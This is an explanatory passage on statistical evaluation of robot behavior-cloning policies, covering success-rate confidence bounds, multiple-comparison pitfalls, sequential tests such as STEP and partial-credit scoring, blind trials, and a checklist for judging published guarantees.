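*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura et al., 2024) tests a cloned robot policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. The policy succeeded in 38 of 50 runs with unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, and in 4 of 50 with another red object in view. Using a bound related to Clopper–Pearson but slightly tighter, the paper concludes with 95% confidence that the success rates were at least 64.1% and 3.5%, respectively. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the policy for the first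 table but not for the second.

These bounds require independent runs, constant conditions and a test plan made beforehand. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a test that continues through sunset, so that the light changes between runs. Small tests are also very noisy. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested the same trained networks twice in blocks of ten runs and found an average difference of two successes. This is about what chance would produce, since two such blocks differ by 1.8 successes on average when each run has a 50% chance of success.

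### Repeated looks and comparisons

Suppose a tester runs 90 deliveries, sees a failure, and starts again. A policy with a 5% failure rate has a 1% chance of passing one test, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one of ten. Trying ten different versions of the network and keeping one that passes creates the same problem. To restore 99% confidence, the tester can divide $\delta$ by ten, which requires 135 perfect runs for each version.

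Sequential tests allow the tester to look after every run. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one for deciding whether a new policy is better than an old one. The evidence $E$ starts at 1. After each policy has completed another run, the tester updates it to

$$E \times \left[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\right],$$

where the scores $r$ lie between 0 and 1 and the tester chooses $\xi$, also between 0 and 1, before seeing them. The test stops in favour of the new policy when $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. With $\xi = 0.5$, eight runs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. If the new policy is no better, $E$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the new policy is better once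 the test has stopped, although the paper's theorem prints it that way.

Scoring with partial credit can settle a comparison in fewer runs. In a simulated task of putting fruit away, this test needed 10 runs per policy with partial credit and about 46 with only success or failure. However, a policy that completes more of the steps on average doesn't necessarily finish the task more often.

The number of runs needed to compare two policies depends mainly on how much their success rates differ. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for success-or-failure results. On a towel-folding task, two versions of a cloned policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs, and the test could have ended after about 20 runs of each. The robot models Octo and OpenVLA placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 runs, and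 the test was inconclusive. If those were the true rates, a reliable comparison would take about 500 runs per model.

An operator who knows which policy is running may also set up the scene more favourably for it. The TRI LBM Team (2025) prevented this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* by running blind trials in random order.

### Choosing between a training-data bound and a test

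For an engineer who wants a number for one finished robot, a test on new tasks is usually better. By Zhu and colleagues' formula for fresh data, 4,096 new tasks with 64 answers to each would give a penalty of 2.4 percentage points instead of 6 to 11, because the length of the description no longer matters. A test also measures the robot's success directly, even if the expert randomised, made mistakes or had information the robot lacked.

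The engineer can sometimes test the policy without having the robot drive. If the expert is deterministic and has the same observations as the policy, 90 held-out demonstrations that the policy matches in full limit the performance gap in the same way. Both tests use data that could have gone into training, and the result covers only the policy tested, so the engineer has to start the test again after retraining the network.

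A training-data bound holds simultaneously for every policy in the chosen code, so the engineer can train on all the data, compare any number of candidates, and still apply the bound to the one they choose. The bound also helps explain why learning worked, because a policy that has a short description and fits many independent runs is unlikely to have memorised them. A successful test shows that a policy works under the tested conditions but doesn't explain why it learned successfully.

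### A checklist for published guarantees

1. What quantity does the guarantee limit: failures over whole runs, errors per step or log loss per token?
2. Is the number better than what was known without data? Compare it with zero, random guessing and the untrained starting model.
3. How many independent runs are there, or independent buildings if the claim is about new buildings? Repeated answers to one task don't count.
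4. What was fixed before anyone saw the data? This should include the policy class, the code and any starting network for a training-data bound, and the stopping rule for a test.
5. Does the guarantee cover the policy on sale? It may apply only to a compressed student, a random mixture of policies or a robot that carries out whole chunks of actions.
6. How many versions and tests were there? Ask about the ones that failed, and whether the stated confidence allows for them.
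7. If the comparison is with an expert, did the expert randomise, make errors or have information that the robot lacks? Ask how good the expert was, too.
8. What has changed since the data were recorded? Check the starting situations, the sensors, the robot's body and the behaviour of people nearby.
9. Can you calculate the number yourself? A formula with an unknown constant shows how the requirement grows, but it can't show that 200 demonstrations were enough.
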